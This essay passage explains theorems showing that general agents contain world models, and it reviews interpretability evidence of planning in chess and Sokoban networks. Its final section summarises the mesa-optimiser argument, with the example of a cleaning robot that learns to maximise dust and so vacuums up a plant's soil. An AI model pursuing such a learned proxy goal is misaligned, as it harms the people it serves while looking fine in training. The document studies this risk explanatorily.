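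Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They count a regulator as good if there is some starting point from which it and its surroundings stay within a chosen set of acceptable states forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses. According to those beliefs, the regulator is meeting its goal.

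Suppose a room warms by 1°C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 22°C and on at 20°C. Once the cycle is running, the room is at 20 or 21°C at the start of any minute with the heater on, and at 21 or 22°C with it off. An observer can treat each pair of temperatures as the thermostat's "belief" about the room while the heater is in that state. When the room reaches 22°C and the heater turns off, the "belief" changes from "20 or 21" to "21 or 22", which includes the new temperature.

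Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer has to choose what counts as the regulator, what its goal is and how to interpret its states. In their example, even a doorstop counts as having a model, but the model is trivial because a doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in has a nontrivial model. The theorem covers both, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular regulator is more like the doorstop or the detective.

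### Recovering a model from choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues also object that Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. Their own theorem defines a world model more strictly, as an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can also refer to programs that generate video.

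The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two possible actions, and the agent can see which state it is in. It is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in order, as well as either-or combinations of such goals. It doesn't choose at random.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

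Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned. They prove that its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is one half and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1, and with 10,001 steps it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The guarantee is poor for rare events, because if P is 0.001, the 101-step agent's error could be about 0.006, six times the probability.

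For example, suppose we want to use a builder's choices to find out how often a wall built in frost survives the night. In this simplified world, she can return to the same frosty site as often as she likes.

1. We give her a goal that involves building 100 walls, and she chooses between two ways of reaching it. If she picks up a trowel first, she succeeds if at most r walls survive. If she picks up a hammer first, she succeeds if more than r survive.
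2. We see which tool she picks up. This shows which result her behaviour treats as more likely.
3. We repeat this for every r from 0 to 100 and note where she switches from the hammer to the trowel.

If each wall has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, the best policy is to pick up the hammer when r is 29 or less and the trowel when it is 30 or more. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives the right probability. A builder with a failure rate of one half could choose wrongly when r is between 28 and 31, but we would still get an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. She never has to state a probability, and we don't need to know anything about her brain. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives us the whole model.

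Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered models was still low.

### Why a termite can do without one

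The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose the builder only wants the wall in front of her to survive the night. She should cover it whether that raises the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 or from 20 per cent to 90. Her choice shows which action is better, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. An agent with longer goals may have to compare one unlikely step with several fairly likely ones, so the sizes of the probabilities matter.

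A termite responding to the soil in front of it is more like an agent that cares only about the next step. It is also a specialist. We can't give it a different goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The termite's rules only have to suit the kinds of places where termites live, and natural selection has already tested them there.

The theorem shows that a successful generalist's behaviour contains enough information to predict its environment. But a giant table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also meet the theorem's assumptions, and we could extract the same probabilities from it. A printed tide table likewise contains information about the moon's movements without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. To infer a mind, we also need evidence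 that something inside the agent represents outcomes and uses those representations to choose. This is likely for a compact agent with many abilities, because a full table of actions would be too large for it to store, but it isn't proven.

### Guessing, poor eyesight and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit to exclude a builder who tosses a coin to choose between the hammer and the trowel. Her chance of success would be one half whatever the value of r. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, but her choices would reveal nothing about r. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

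The extended theorem also covers agents that can't tell which state they are in. If every state looks the same, such an agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by making one well-informed choice at the start and then wandering at random, and it may reach the goal without ever finding out.

The result depends on defining goals by what actually happens in the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slowness counted against the agent, because wandering would no longer be good enough.

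Adapting to new surroundings takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. For example, knowing that damp and cracked mortar go together may be enough for a builder's ordinary planning. But if somebody waterproofs the wall, she has to know whether the damp caused the cracks or the cracks let in the damp.

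Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that has to work out for itself which environment it is in. Suppose a builder works on two sites that look identical, but one is on clay and needs deep foundations, while the other is on rock and needs shallow ones. If the wrong foundations lose her 10 points and she averages within 1 point of the best possible score on each site, she can be wrong at most a tenth of the time on each. Yamin and colleagues prove that her memory must then differ between the sites. In this example, someone who could read her memory as she began to dig could tell which site she was on at least 90 per cent of the time.

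Remembering "clay" or "rock" is far less than having a model of the world. Yamin and colleagues show that we can also recover the local effects of actions from an agent's memory, but only if the memory contains enough information to predict how well the agent could do on a suitable set of additional goals.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal workings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero, running it without the program's usual search through future positions. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without thinking ahead. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92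 per cent accuracy.

This alone wouldn't show that the network used the information. So Jenner and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a different board position and checked how much its choice of move changed. Changes at the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect. The network was therefore using information about later moves to choose its next one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compared several lines of play, which they would have called search.

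Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several lines. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find partway through its calculation and then abandon. The study attributes these failures to learned habits that override the look-ahead. So a system can work out the right answer and still not act on it, and we would underestimate what it computes if we judged it only by its behaviour.

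The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, because the player can't pull a box back. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error. Its designers had given it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues would count the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did.

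They first trained simple classifiers to predict two things about each square from the agent's internal activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The classifiers did far better with the agent's activity than with the board alone. Richens and colleagues warn that part of the model a classifier seems to find can come from the classifier itself. That is unlikely here, since the smallest classifiers had only 160 adjustable numbers and used only one square's activity at a time.

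Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch the paths develop as the agent processed a position. The agent extended several paths at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one case it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute.

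Finally, Bush and colleagues found that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering the activity that represented its plans. This rules out the possibility that the paths were an unused by-product. The agent represents where boxes will go before it moves them and uses that representation to choose its moves. Within Sokoban, it therefore has a mind as defined here, although a very narrow one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it is conscious.

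### How a mindless search can produce a planner

Nobody wrote a planning procedure for the Sokoban agent. Training repeatedly adjusted the agent's numbers in ways that made rewarded moves more likely, without any prediction that the adjustments would produce planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes this possibility in general terms. A "base optimiser", such as a training process, searches for a system that scores well on some objective. The system it finds may also be an optimiser, with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a "mesa-optimiser".

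Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and just follow rules that evolution has favoured. But human brains also search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

A mindless process might favour a planner because one procedure for working out good responses can be short, while storing a separate response for each of many situations takes up an enormous amount of space. Block's table is impractical for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely when tasks are varied and the system has to be compact, and less likely when a few fixed rules are enough or the system has to respond very quickly, since searching takes time.

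This also partly explains where a table's entries or a builder's skill come from. They may come from a mind, but selection can produce that mind. The Sokoban agent shows on a small scale how a process with no foresight can produce a system that has some.

The new planner may not aim at what the original process selected for. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet they often use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learns to collect as much dust as possible. During training, this keeps the floor clean, so nobody notices a problem. In a house with a potted plant, the robot might vacuum up the soil.
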